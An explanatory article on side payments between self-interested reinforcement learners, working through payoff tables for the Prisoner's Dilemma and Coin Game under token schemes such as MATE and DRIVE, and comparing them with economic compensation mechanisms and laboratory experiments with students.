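# Side payments between self-interested reinforcement learners: how incentive tokens change learned behaviour

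## Social dilemmas, independent learners and the Coin Game

The Coin Game is a small grid world in which two reinforcement learners, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins. When the red agent steps onto a blue coin, it gains 1 point and the blue agent loses 2. This lowers their combined score by 1 point but raises the red agent's own score, which is the only score it learns from.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its policy (the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation) to increase its total reward. When several agents train together and each maximises its own total, they often end up in a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In the Coin Game, an agent defects by taking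 the other agent's coins.

One proposed remedy is to let the agents pay each other. A side payment is a reward that one agent passes to another in addition to the environment's reward, and the recipient learns from the sum, called its shaped reward. The payment can also be negative. If red were charged more than 1 point for each blue coin it picked up, taking blue coins would stop being worthwhile. Researchers call these methods peer incentivization, and some of them produce a lot of cooperation in simulation. What this implies for self-interested agents depends on who bears the cost of the payment and whether such an agent would make it if its designers had not built it in.

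### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) calls T > R greed, because it tempts a player to exploit a cooperator, and P > S fear, because a player does worse by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too.

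Much of the research on learning agents uses the same set of numbers:

| Payoff to the agent | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = −1 | S = −3 |
| Agent defects | T = 0 | P = −2 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get if both cooperated. When the game is repeated, theorists add the condition 2R > T + S, because otherwise two players could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. The condition holds here, since −2 is greater than −3.

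### Why independent learners drift to defection

An independent learner updates its policy from its own observations and rewards, and treats every other agent as part of the environment. Independent learning without side payments is called naive learning and is the usual baseline in this field.

Most of the experiments use some form of policy gradient, which works as follows. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action that it took, it adds up the rewards that came afterwards, usually giving later ones somewhat less weight; the sum is the return, G. From this it subtracts a baseline, b, which is roughly the return that it expected in that situation. If the difference is positive, the agent makes the action more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. Then it plays a new batch with the changed policy. In symbols, the policy's parameters θ move by

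δ · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | τ)

where π(a | τ) is the probability of action a given the agent's history τ, the gradient ∇ is the direction in θ that raises that probability fastest, and δ is the step size. The other agent's reward appears nowhere in this expression.

With the payoffs above, if the other agent cooperates half the time, defecting yields 0 or −2, an average of −1, and cooperating yields −1 or −3, an average of −2. Relative to a baseline of −1.5, defection scores +0.5 and cooperation −0.5, so the update shifts probability towards defection. If the other agent has been learning too and now cooperates only one time in ten, defecting averages −1.8 and cooperating −2.8. Both averages are lower, but the gap between them, which drives the update, is still 1.

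In general, if an agent cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y, the agent's expected reward per round is 2y − x − 2. The agent controls only x, and lowering x always raises its reward. The larger term, 2y, depends on its partner. Each agent therefore shifts from cooperating to defecting, which raises its own reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2, until both always defect and receive −2 per round.

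Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove a version of this for whole populations. Each learner adjusts only its probability x of cooperating, which changes on average at a rate proportional to −c·x²(1 − x)², where c is what a player gives up per round by cooperating (1 in the table above). The rate is never positive, so the population converges to pure defection from any starting mix, whether partners always stay together or always swap at random. Under this formula, an agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time changes about 600 times more slowly than one at 50 per cent, so a short training run could make cooperation look more stable than it is.

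Those learners have no memory. A learner that remembers past moves might discover, as people who meet repeatedly can, how to reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) works out the conditions for this, using agents that react to their partner's last move. Each agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected, so the difference r = p − q measures how strongly it reciprocates. If an agent raises its rate of cooperation, a partner with reciprocity r raises its own by r times as much. In the payoffs above, a unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so the agent gets back 2r for every 1 it gives up. It therefore gains from cooperating more only if r is above one half.

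Agents that begin with random policies usually fall short of that threshold. If p and q each start uniformly at random between 0 and 1, r averages zero and exceeds one half only one time in eight. A typical learner therefore gets less reward from cooperating with its partner than from defecting, so both learn to cooperate less. Agents with memory tend strongly towards mutual defection but do not always reach it. Wolfe and Plotkin's populations settle on cooperation if their members learn at different speeds, but their isolated pairs converged to mutual defection even with noise in the updates.

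Training experiments give the same result. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave pairs of naive learners a memory of the last round, so each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Over 50 training runs, the agents finished with an average of −1.98 each per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection. They did so even when they learned from exact gradients instead of estimates from samples, which rules out noisy learning as the explanation. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same outcome and compared it with random play. A pair earns an average of −3 per round by acting at random and −4 by defecting, so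 training left both agents worse off than no training.

### The Coin Game and its payoffs

An agent can cooperate or defect with a single action in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in most situations of interest either one takes a long sequence of ordinary actions that the agent has to learn. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game to study this harder case.

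In the usual form of the Coin Game, one coin lies on the board at a time, red or blue with equal chance. An agent collects it by moving onto its square and receives 1 point whatever the colour. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. A new coin of random colour then appears at a random position. Lerer and Peysakhovich used a five-by-five board and games of about 500 steps. Later experiments by Phan and colleagues and by Altmann and colleagues use games of 150 steps and include a version with four agents. In that version, each agent can recognise its own coins but cannot tell which of the other agents the remaining coins belong to.

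To see that this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, let a cooperator go only for coins of its own colour and a defector for every coin. Suppose also that when both go for the same coin, each gets it half the time. The red agent's expected points are then as follows:

| Behaviour | If the coin is red | If the coin is blue | Average per coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0 | R = 0.5 |
| Both defect | ½·1 + ½·(−2) = −0.5 | ½·1 = 0.5 | P = 0 |
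| Red defects, blue cooperates | 1 | ½·1 = 0.5 | T = 0.75 |
| Red cooperates, blue defects | ½·1 + ½·(−2) = −0.5 | 0 | S = −0.25 |

The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Defecting gains an agent 0.25 per coin whatever the other does, and reduces the other's payoff by 0.75. The loss is three times the gain, rather than twice, because the victim loses 2 points and also misses the 1 point it would have earned by collecting the coin itself.

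Altmann and colleagues give the same R and P but T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 in the appendix to their paper on DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange payments based on differences between their rewards. Their T adds 1 for the agent's own coin to 0.5 for its half share of the other agent's coin. That is the total from two coins, one of each colour, so it needs halving to give a figure per coin. S needs halving too. R and P are already per coin, so the table mixes two scales.

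Adding up the pair's points confirms this. When one agent defects, the wrong agent collects a quarter of all coins. Each correctly collected coin adds 1 to the joint score and each wrong one adds 1 − 2 = −1, so the pair makes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per coin, which is the sum of 0.75 and −0.25. The printed figures sum to 1, which would be right only if every coin went to the correct agent. The error does not affect Altmann and colleagues' conclusion that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the order of the four payoffs is unchanged. It does matter for calculating how large a payment has to be, because it makes the temptation to defect, T − R, look like 1 when it is 0.25.

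Unlike the agents in the derivation, real agents do not split every contested coin evenly. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran tournaments between trained cooperators and trained defectors, and their scores imply payoffs per game of about 109 for T, 68 for R, 2 for P and −56 for S. T is 1.6 times R, close to the 1.5 in the derivation and far from the 3 in the printed figures. The exploited cooperator did worse than the derivation predicts, perhaps because a defector clears coins faster, so more coins appear per game.

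The payoffs also depend on what happens when both agents reach a coin at the same time. Phan and colleagues and Altmann and colleagues randomise the order in which agents move, so only one agent gets a contested coin. In *JaxMARL* (2023), a widely used software library, both agents collect it. Under that rule, if every contested coin is a tie, T rises to 1 and S falls to −0.5. The temptation is then twice as large, so a payment of a given size may not have the same effect in both implementations.

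Naive learners behave in the Coin Game much as they do in the matrix game. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents in which each agent received only its own points, and the agents learned to pick up every coin. When each agent instead received the sum of both agents' points, the agents learned to take only matching coins. The algorithm can evidently learn to cooperate, but selfish training gives the agents no incentive to do so. Foerster and colleagues likewise found that naive learners collect coins regardless of colour.

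### Measuring cooperation

The main measure of cooperation in the Coin Game is the own-coin rate, the share of collected coins that match the collector's colour. Two agents that ignore colour score 0.5 by chance, and four score 0.25. A perfectly cooperative group scores 1.

The other common measure is efficiency, the sum of all agents' environment rewards. It excludes side payments because agents could otherwise raise the total by giving each other tokens while still taking each other's coins.

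Efficiency per coin is twice the own-coin rate minus 1, because a matching coin adds 1 to the group's total and any other coin subtracts 1. For two agents that ignore colour, it is zero however many coins they collect. For four such agents it is −0.5, so each further coin lowers the group's total. This probably explains why naive learners in Phan and colleagues' experiments did about as well as random agents in the two-player game but significantly worse than random with four players. Training had made them better at reaching coins but no more selective about their colour. Agents can also have a high own-coin rate while collecting very few coins, so neither measure is enough alone.

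### Three other games

Three more environments recur in the experiments.

In Harvest, agents earn 1 point per apple. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, so a group that picks them all has none left to collect for the rest of the episode. Agents can also tag each other with a beam, which in Phan and colleagues' version stops the target from acting for 25 steps.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes Cleanup in its suite of test environments. Cleanup also rewards agents for picking apples, but the apples grow only if some agent keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns no reward itself, so each agent does best if it picks apples while others clean.

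In Escape Room, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent that leaves through a door gets 10 points, but only while a set number of other agents pull a lever, and each of those agents loses 1 point. With five agents and a lever that needs two, the best possible total is 28, which *IQ-Flow* (2023) gives as the optimum. Reaching it requires two agents to accept a loss.

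In these games, an agent that overharvests or leaves the river dirty harms everyone a little, and the harm comes later. This makes it harder to work out whom to pay, and for what, than in the Coin Game, where a red agent that takes a blue coin immediately harms one identifiable victim.

### How payments differ

Side payments can have a fixed or learned size. In MATE, the token protocol of Phan and colleagues, every payment is an incentive token of a set size, 1 by default. LIO, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead trains an incentive function, a neural network that maps an agent's observations, including the others' actions, to the amount it pays each of them. A fixed token is simple, but someone has to choose a size that suits the game's payoffs. Learning the amount avoids that choice but requires enough experience to get it right. DRIVE falls between the two, since it uses a formula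 to set each payment from the agents' current rewards.

Some methods allow only rewards, and others allow penalties too. Agents in LIO can only give rewards, as can agents in Gifting, which adds giving a reward to the list of ordinary actions. MATE can also subtract a token from an agent's reward. In the Coin Game, a reward-only method can reward red for leaving blue coins alone, while a method with penalties can also penalise red for taking them. Phan and colleagues argue that agents that cannot penalise exploitation learn a naive kind of cooperation that is easy to destabilise.

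Payment schemes also differ in where the payment comes from. A payment is budget-balanced if the payer loses exactly what the recipient gains. Reward exchange, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues implement, has this property because each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so the group's total stays the same. Gifting has a zero-sum version, in which the giver pays, and a version that draws gifts from a separate budget. In MATE, the token does not come out of the sender's own reward. With two agents, a recipient that accepts the token sends a positive one back, and both rewards go up. A recipient that rejects it sends back a negative one, so sending can still lower the sender's reward. Tokens that come out of nobody's reward are easy to arrange in a simulator, where rewards are only numbers, but much harder to arrange among parties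 with real money or resources at stake.

The last difference is whether a payment follows from a built-in rule or from the agent's own choice. A MATE agent sends a token whenever its situation, by its own estimate, has not got worse. It cannot learn to stop, because the rule is part of the training procedure, not the policy. In Gifting the agent chooses whether to give, and if giving does not raise its own return, training will make giving rarer. LIO agents also choose, learning the payments that serve their own interests, but their designers give them a model of how the recipients learn. An experiment with a built-in rule can show that payments change behaviour once agents make them, but not that a self-interested agent would make them.

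## How a token changes the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is each player's dominant action, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Large enough side payments can make cooperation dominant instead.

### The MATE table

A MATE agent sends its token, worth x, when it has done no worse than it expected. Its partner replies with +x if its own reward plus the token meets its expectations, and with −x if not. Altmann and colleagues condense this into a payoff table. Two cooperators each send a token and each get a positive reply, so both gain 2x. If only one agent defects, the defector sends a token, and the exploited agent keeps it but replies with −x. Two defectors send nothing. With the standard payoffs, the agent's shaped reward is:

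| Outcome | Shaped reward | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R + 2x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the agent defects | T − x | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | S + x | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Both defect | P | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R + 2x ≥ T − x, which means x ≥ (T − R)/3. Against a defector, the condition is S + x ≥ P, or x ≥ P − S. Cooperation is therefore dominant if

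x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

For the standard payoffs, the two terms are 1 for fear and 1/3 for greed, so the token must be worth at least 1 to remove both. This is also MATE's default value. A token of 0.5 removes greed but not fear. Each agent then does best by copying the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. With a token of exactly 1, an agent facing a defector gets −2 whether it cooperates or defects.

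The table also shows how strong a learner's incentive to cooperate is. If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns x − 1 + 2xy more than defecting on average. Without tokens this difference is −1, the constant pull towards defection described earlier. With x = 1 it is 2y, which is positive unless the partner never cooperates. Agents that start out cooperating half the time gain from cooperating more as soon as x exceeds 0.5. A token below the threshold can therefore be enough for simple learners without memory to learn to cooperate, provided they start out cooperating often enough.

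### Payments that come out of the payer's reward

Now suppose each agent pays p out of its own reward whenever the other cooperates. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) gives the payoff table for such promises. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each agent still gets R. If only one defects, it pays p to the cooperator and receives no payment, so it gets T − p and the cooperator gets S + p. If both defect, neither pays and their payoffs stay the same.

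Cooperating is now at least as good against a cooperator if R ≥ T − p, and against a defector if S + p ≥ P. Both hold when

p ≥ max(T − R, P − S),

which is again 1 for the standard payoffs. No separate penalty is needed, because the defector's own payment to its victim already makes defecting unprofitable.

In one of the games in Charness and colleagues, player 1 gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 by defecting against a defector. If player 2 promises to pay 16 for cooperation, the payment is more than the first gain but less than the second, so player 1 does better to cooperate with a cooperator but still does better to defect against a defector.

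With x = p, the MATE table and the balanced table differ only in the cell where both agents cooperate. There, the balanced payments leave the pair's total at 2R, while MATE raises it to 2R + 4x. Under MATE with a token of 1, a pair that earns −2 from the environment learns from a total of +2. When one agent defects, both schemes take the same amount from the defector as they give to the victim. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MATE increases the total reward and thereby changes the game.

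This extra reward lowers the payment needed to overcome greed from T − R to (T − R)/3, but it doesn't change the payment needed to overcome fear. In the standard payoffs, fear sets the threshold, so MATE needs a token as large as the balanced payment. The extra reward matters more in a game such as T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, where the threshold is 1 for MATE and 2 for the balanced payment.

At p = 1, the balanced payment leaves an agent indifferent between its actions, whatever its partner does, so a policy-gradient learner has no expected gradient toward either one. A slightly larger p gives cooperation the higher payoff. The upper limit on p is R − S, or 2, because that is all a partner's cooperation is worth to an agent that cooperates itself. Even if such payments would work, self-interested players might not promise them.

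### How DRIVE makes cooperation dominant

DRIVE calculates the payment from the agents' rewards instead of using a fixed amount. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its partner the value of the reward it has just received, u. The partner subtracts u from its own average reward so far in the current round of training, ū, and returns the difference, Δ = ū − u. The first agent adds Δ to its reward, and the partner subtracts Δ from its own.

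Suppose one agent keeps exploiting the other. The defector reports T, and the victim, whose average has settled at S, returns S − T. The defector's shaped reward is T + (S − T) = S, and the victim's is S − (S − T) = T. In the standard payoffs, the defector gets −3 and the victim 0. If both cooperate or both defect, their rewards equal their averages, Δ is zero and nothing changes. The three schemes compare as follows:

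| Outcome | No payments | MATE, x = 1 | Balanced, p = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the agent defects | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Cooperation is dominant under DRIVE. Against a cooperator, an agent gets R by cooperating and S by defecting, and R > S. Against a defector, it gets T by cooperating and P by defecting, and T > P. Both inequalities follow from T > R > P > S, so cooperation is dominant under DRIVE in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

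DRIVE's table is the balanced table with p = T − S. This value always exceeds both T − R and P − S, and in the standard payoffs it is 3, three times the minimum. The long-run effect is the same as if each agent learned from the other's reward instead of its own.

With two agents, the token moves reward from the defector to the cooperator and leaves their total unchanged. In larger groups the total can change, because each agent uses only the most negative Δ it receives and the most negative Δ it sends. If one defector earning T exploits two cooperators who each earn S, the defector drops to S and both cooperators rise to T, so the group's total rises by T − S.

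### Changing the scale of the rewards

If all the standard payoffs are multiplied by 10 and the MATE token stays at 1, mutual cooperation pays −10 + 2 = −8 and defecting on a cooperator pays 0 − 1 = −1. Cooperating with a defector pays −29, and defecting against a defector pays −20. Defection is dominant again, even though the multiplication changes only the units of the standard payoffs and keeps their order.

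If every reward u becomes cu + b, with c positive, the gaps that set the MATE threshold become c(P − S) and c(T − R)/3, so the token must grow in proportion to c. The constant b does not change the gaps or the threshold. Altmann and colleagues use this to prove that no fixed token x can secure cooperation for every rescaling, because a large enough c pushes the threshold above x.

Many training methods already rescale each agent's returns to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Altmann and colleagues point out that this protects an ordinary learner from changes in the scale of its rewards but does not fix a token scheme. The agent adds the token to its reward before the rescaling, so the token remains too small relative to the other rewards.

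DRIVE avoids the problem because its payments are differences between rewards. After the change, Δ becomes (cū + b) − (cu + b) = cΔ. The shaped reward becomes c times its old value plus b, so the order of the four payoffs in the DRIVE table stays the same. With the rewards multiplied by 10, a lone defector gets −30 instead of the −10 it would get by cooperating. The argument holds only if c and b are the same for every agent, since otherwise the agents would be subtracting rewards in different units. It also does not cover changes such as capping large rewards, which no single c and b can describe.

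A payment also scales with the rewards if it is a fixed share of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains dominant. Rescaling or shifting the rewards does not change this limit. In their two-player example, where cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, the limit is three quarters. In the standard payoffs, cooperating gives the partner only 2, so the limit is two thirds. A lone defector then hands over a third of the gap between T and S. This payment is 1 in the original game and 10 when the rewards are multiplied by 10, which equals the minimum balanced payment in each case.

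### When expectations adapt

The MATE table assumes that two cooperators always send each other tokens and that two defectors never do. But an agent decides whether to send a token by comparing its results with its expectations, not by checking who cooperated. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) describe this difference as surprise in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*. An agent sends a token even when its surprise is exactly zero, so one that has learned to expect little can send tokens even after poor results.

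The papers on MATE and DRIVE do not calculate how this changes the payoff table. The rough calculation below treats an agent's expectation as a single number, the reward it usually receives per round.

The table looks right for agents early in training. Two agents that act at random earn −1.5 each per round on average, and every entry follows from comparing rewards with that figure. An agent sends a token after mutual cooperation, which gives it −1, but not after mutual defection, which gives it −2. An exploited agent that receives a token of 1 has −2 in total, still less than the −1.5 it expected, so it replies with −1.

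Two agents that have both defected for long enough come to expect −2. Another −2 is no worse than expected, so each agent sends a token and accepts the other's. Mutual defection then gives each agent P + 2x instead of P. An agent that cooperates while the other defects gets S + x, which is 1 + x less, so no token size makes cooperation dominant.

The extra payments to defectors do not last, because agents train their expectations on rewards that include the tokens. Once two defectors expect more than −2, the environment's reward of −2 falls short, and they stop sending tokens until their expectations fall again. The same thing happens to cooperators who have come to expect R + 2x, because the environment gives them only R. If expectations settle quickly, cooperators and defectors get roughly the same small bonus in the long run, and the 2x meant to reward cooperation largely disappears.

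Tokens can still punish a sudden defection. Suppose both agents are used to about −1 from mutual cooperation and one of them defects once. The defector gets 0 and sends a token, which leaves its victim with −3 + x. If x is below 2, the victim has less than its usual −1, so it replies with −x and the defector ends up with −x. Defecting is then worse than cooperating if x is above 1. If x is 2 or more, the token fully makes up for the victim's loss, so the victim accepts it and the defector gets a bonus. By this reckoning, settled cooperation is safe only if the token lies between T − R, which is 1, and R − S, which is 2. This is also the range in which a balanced payment deters defection without costing the payer more than its partner's cooperation is worth.

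Escaping from settled defection is harder. If both agents expect −2 and one tries cooperating, the other gets 0 and sends a token. With x = 1, the cooperator gets −3 + 1 = −2, exactly what it expected, so it accepts. The defector then gets 0 + 1 = 1, instead of the −1 in the table. A token just large enough to compensate a lone cooperator therefore leads the cooperator to reward the agent exploiting it. Mutual cooperation would also give that agent 1. While expectations stay at −2, an agent that cooperates instead of defecting therefore gains nothing against a cooperator and loses 2 points against a defector.

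Phan and colleagues tested two versions of MATE. In one, an agent compares its reward with the average of its past shaped rewards, much as in the calculation above. With a token of 1, agents using this version converged to mutual defection. The standard version, which reached cooperation, also counts changes in the reward that an agent expects later. An exploited agent can then register a drop larger than its immediate loss, which makes it more likely to punish a defector. These results fit the calculation but only weakly confirm it, because the two versions also differ in how noisy their estimates are.

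The DRIVE table has fewer problems under the same check. Requests between two settled defectors don't change their payoffs, because their rewards are equal. If one agent steadily exploits the other, a request from either agent swaps T and S, and requests from both double the transfer.

The token is weak against a single defection after long cooperation. The victim's average is then still close to R, not S, so the defector's shaped reward is about T + (R − T) = R, almost exactly what it would have got by cooperating. The full swap happens only after repeated exploitation has pulled the victim's average down. Altmann and colleagues state this assumption in their proof, which describes steady play after the averages have caught up.

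### What payoff tables cannot settle

Even a correct payoff table shows only which action has the higher payoff. Altmann and colleagues note that making cooperation dominant does not guarantee that learning converges to it. Convergence is easier in a matrix game, because an agent with only two actions can try both many times. In the Coin Game, an agent has to discover long sequences of moves while its partner's policy and its own expectations are changing.

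The MATE table also puts no upper limit on the token. Every value above 1 satisfies both inequalities, and larger values satisfy them by a wider margin. However, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found in *MEDIATE* that a token in the Coin Game can fail because it is too large or too small. A token of 1 stopped working when they scaled down the game's rewards. Smaller rewards lower the threshold, so according to the table, cooperation should have become easier.

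One reason is that environments such as the Coin Game and Harvest offer more than the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, including doing nothing. With large tokens in the four-player Coin Game, Phan and colleagues saw a single agent "bribe" the others to move elsewhere while it collected the coins. In Harvest, agents could earn more by standing near each other and exchanging large tokens than by picking apples.

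## Would self-interested players choose to pay? Economic theory and experiments with people

In MATE and DRIVE, agents pay because the payment rule is part of their training. Economists have studied what happens when paying is a choice and the payer bears the cost. The players in their models know the payoffs, reason about each other and care only about their own totals.

### Offers before play

*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) proposed a family of two-stage procedures called compensation mechanisms. In the version for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players first make simultaneous, binding offers to pay each other for cooperating. They then see both offers and choose whether to cooperate. The players set the amounts themselves, without a regulator. The payments are budget-balanced because all the money passes from one player to the other.

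With the standard payoffs, an offer of 1 exactly covers the cost of cooperating. Suppose that a player who is indifferent cooperates. If only one player makes an offer, the other accepts and cooperates, which gives it −3 + 1 = −2, while the player who made the offer defects and gets 0 − 1 = −1. If both make offers, both cooperate and the payments cancel. The player's own payoff is therefore:

| | Other offers 1 | Other offers nothing |
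|---|---|---|
| Player offers 1 | −1 (both cooperate) | −1 (only the other cooperates) |
| Player offers nothing | −2 (only the player cooperates) | −2 (both defect) |

Offering 1 is better than offering nothing, whatever the other player offers, because it buys the other player's cooperation, which is worth 2 to the player who pays.

An offer below 1 would not change the other player's behaviour, and an offer above 1 would waste money. Offers of 1 followed by mutual cooperation therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its plan, either at the start or after seeing the offers. Charness and colleagues present Qin's (2002) general conditions for offers that lead to cooperation in this way. With the standard payoffs, only an offer of 1 from each player meets these conditions.

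The mechanism does not work in every Prisoner's Dilemma. One of Qin's conditions is that neither player's net payment exceeds its gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Suppose one player needs a payment of 5 to cooperate and the other needs 1. The second player then pays 4 more than it receives, so it will not make the offer if it gains only 3 from the move to mutual cooperation. Both players must also know each other's payoffs to work out how much to offer.

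### When players can promise anything

In the compensation mechanism, a player can pay only for the other's cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, let players promise payments that depend on any combination of actions, including their own. They found that even with this freedom, the outcome is not always efficient, including when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

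However, a player can also use a promise to commit itself to an action. In the game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both players can cooperate and get 3 if each offers 2 for the other's cooperation. But player 1 could instead promise player 2 a payment of 10 whenever player 1 itself cooperates, and 1.1 whenever player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates.

The promise of 10 ensures that player 1 will defect, even though player 2 offers it 2 to cooperate. Player 2 now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Player 1 ends up with 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 instead of 3, and the pair's total falls from 6 to 5.

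Player 2 cannot prevent this by choosing its own promises more carefully, because player 1 can also promise to hand back anything that player 2 pays. Each player can get nearly 4 this way, whatever the other has promised. The pair never has more than 6 to share, so in any agreement at least one player gets 3 or less and would do better by breaking it. So no fixed pair of promises can sustain mutual cooperation.

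This manoeuvre yields T − (P − S), so it beats mutual cooperation when greed (T − R) exceeds fear (P − S). In the standard payoffs the two are equal, and the manoeuvre yields 0 − 1 = −1, the same as mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation therefore survives, but a player would lose nothing by deviating. Greed and fear are also equal in the Coin Game payoffs derived earlier, at 0.25 each. In the scores from Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournaments, fear is larger than greed, at 58 points against 41, so an agent would lose by trying the manoeuvre.

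According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a reply to Jackson and Wilkie, two players who take turns making offers can reach some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers do not support. All of these models assume that promises are enforced, as are the contracts between trained agents discussed later.

### What an outside party would have to pay

The payer could also be someone outside the game, such as a network operator who wants users to cooperate. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, asked how much this outsider must spend if it cannot change the rules or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players must trust it to pay.

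Sometimes the outside party doesn't have to spend anything. In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself, but if both choose the same service, each gets half as much. The outside party promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is now agent 1's best choice whatever agent 2 does, and the slow service is agent 2's best choice whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different services, and the outside party owes neither payment.

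In general, the cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own action. The cost is zero if the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain this way.

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so an outside party that wants to make cooperation an equilibrium has to pay each player 1, or 2 in total, every round. Cooperation raises the players' joint payoff from the game itself from −4 to −2, so a party that valued each point as much as the players do would only break even. MATE with a token of 1 adds twice this minimum to the pair's rewards.

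The calculation also requires the outside party to know the payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a payer that doesn't know them at first and infers them by watching how learning agents respond to different payments. This can be expensive. In one of the paper's examples, an agent prefers an action that gives all the others zero whatever they do. To learn anything about the others' payoffs, the payer must give that agent 1 in every round to keep it from taking this action.

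### Experiments with people

Andreoni and Varian (1999) were the first to test the compensation mechanism on the Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. According to Charness and colleagues, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 9, 6, 3 and 0 for one player and 11, 7, 4 and 0 for the other. Theory predicts that the first player will offer 4 and the second 3, or 5 and 4 if offers must be whole numbers. Allowing offers raised the cooperation rate from 26 to 50 per cent.

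Charness and colleagues ran a harder test, using three games in which fear exceeds greed. In these games, a range of offers can support cooperation, but after most of them mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so each player still has to trust the other to cooperate.

The researchers ran nine sessions with 16 students each. In six sessions the students could make offers, and in the other three they played the same games without offers. Each student played 25 rounds and earned about $15 for an hour. Partners were drawn at random for each round from a group of four. The researchers looked for students with high grades or degrees in mathematics or science, because they wanted to see offers of the sizes that theory predicts.

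| Cooperation rate | Without offers | With offers |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The students were willing to pay. In about 68 per cent of cases, the two offers were large enough to make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. The offers in those cases averaged 13 or 14, while a player could gain only 8 or 12 by defecting against a cooperator, depending on the game and role. Most students thus offered more than the minimum needed.

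Cooperation rates were 18 to 38 percentage points lower when at least one offer was exactly at the minimum than when both were above it. A player who receives the minimum offer gains nothing by cooperating, rather than defecting, when the other player cooperates. Charness and colleagues suggest that such a player may defect out of annoyance, since they lose nothing by it and hurt a partner who was trying to keep all the gains. A payer who reasoned as the theory assumes would offer only the minimum, which would have been a mistake with these students.

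Among offers above the minimum, larger ones also worked better. In one of the statistical models, increasing an offer by 5 raised the recipient's chance of cooperating by about 15 percentage points. The amount the recipient had promised to pay the other player made no detectable difference. Equal offers were the most successful. In Game 1, both players cooperated 77 per cent of the time after equal offers that met the theory's conditions, compared with 52 per cent when the offers narrowed the gap between their payoffs and 40 per cent when the offers widened it.

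Even after offers that should have led to cooperation, the students often defected. Both players cooperated in only 54 per cent of these cases in Game 1, 60 per cent in Game 2 and 29 per cent in Game 3. The rate may have been lower in Game 3 because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation added only 20 to the pair's total there, compared with 40 in the other two games.

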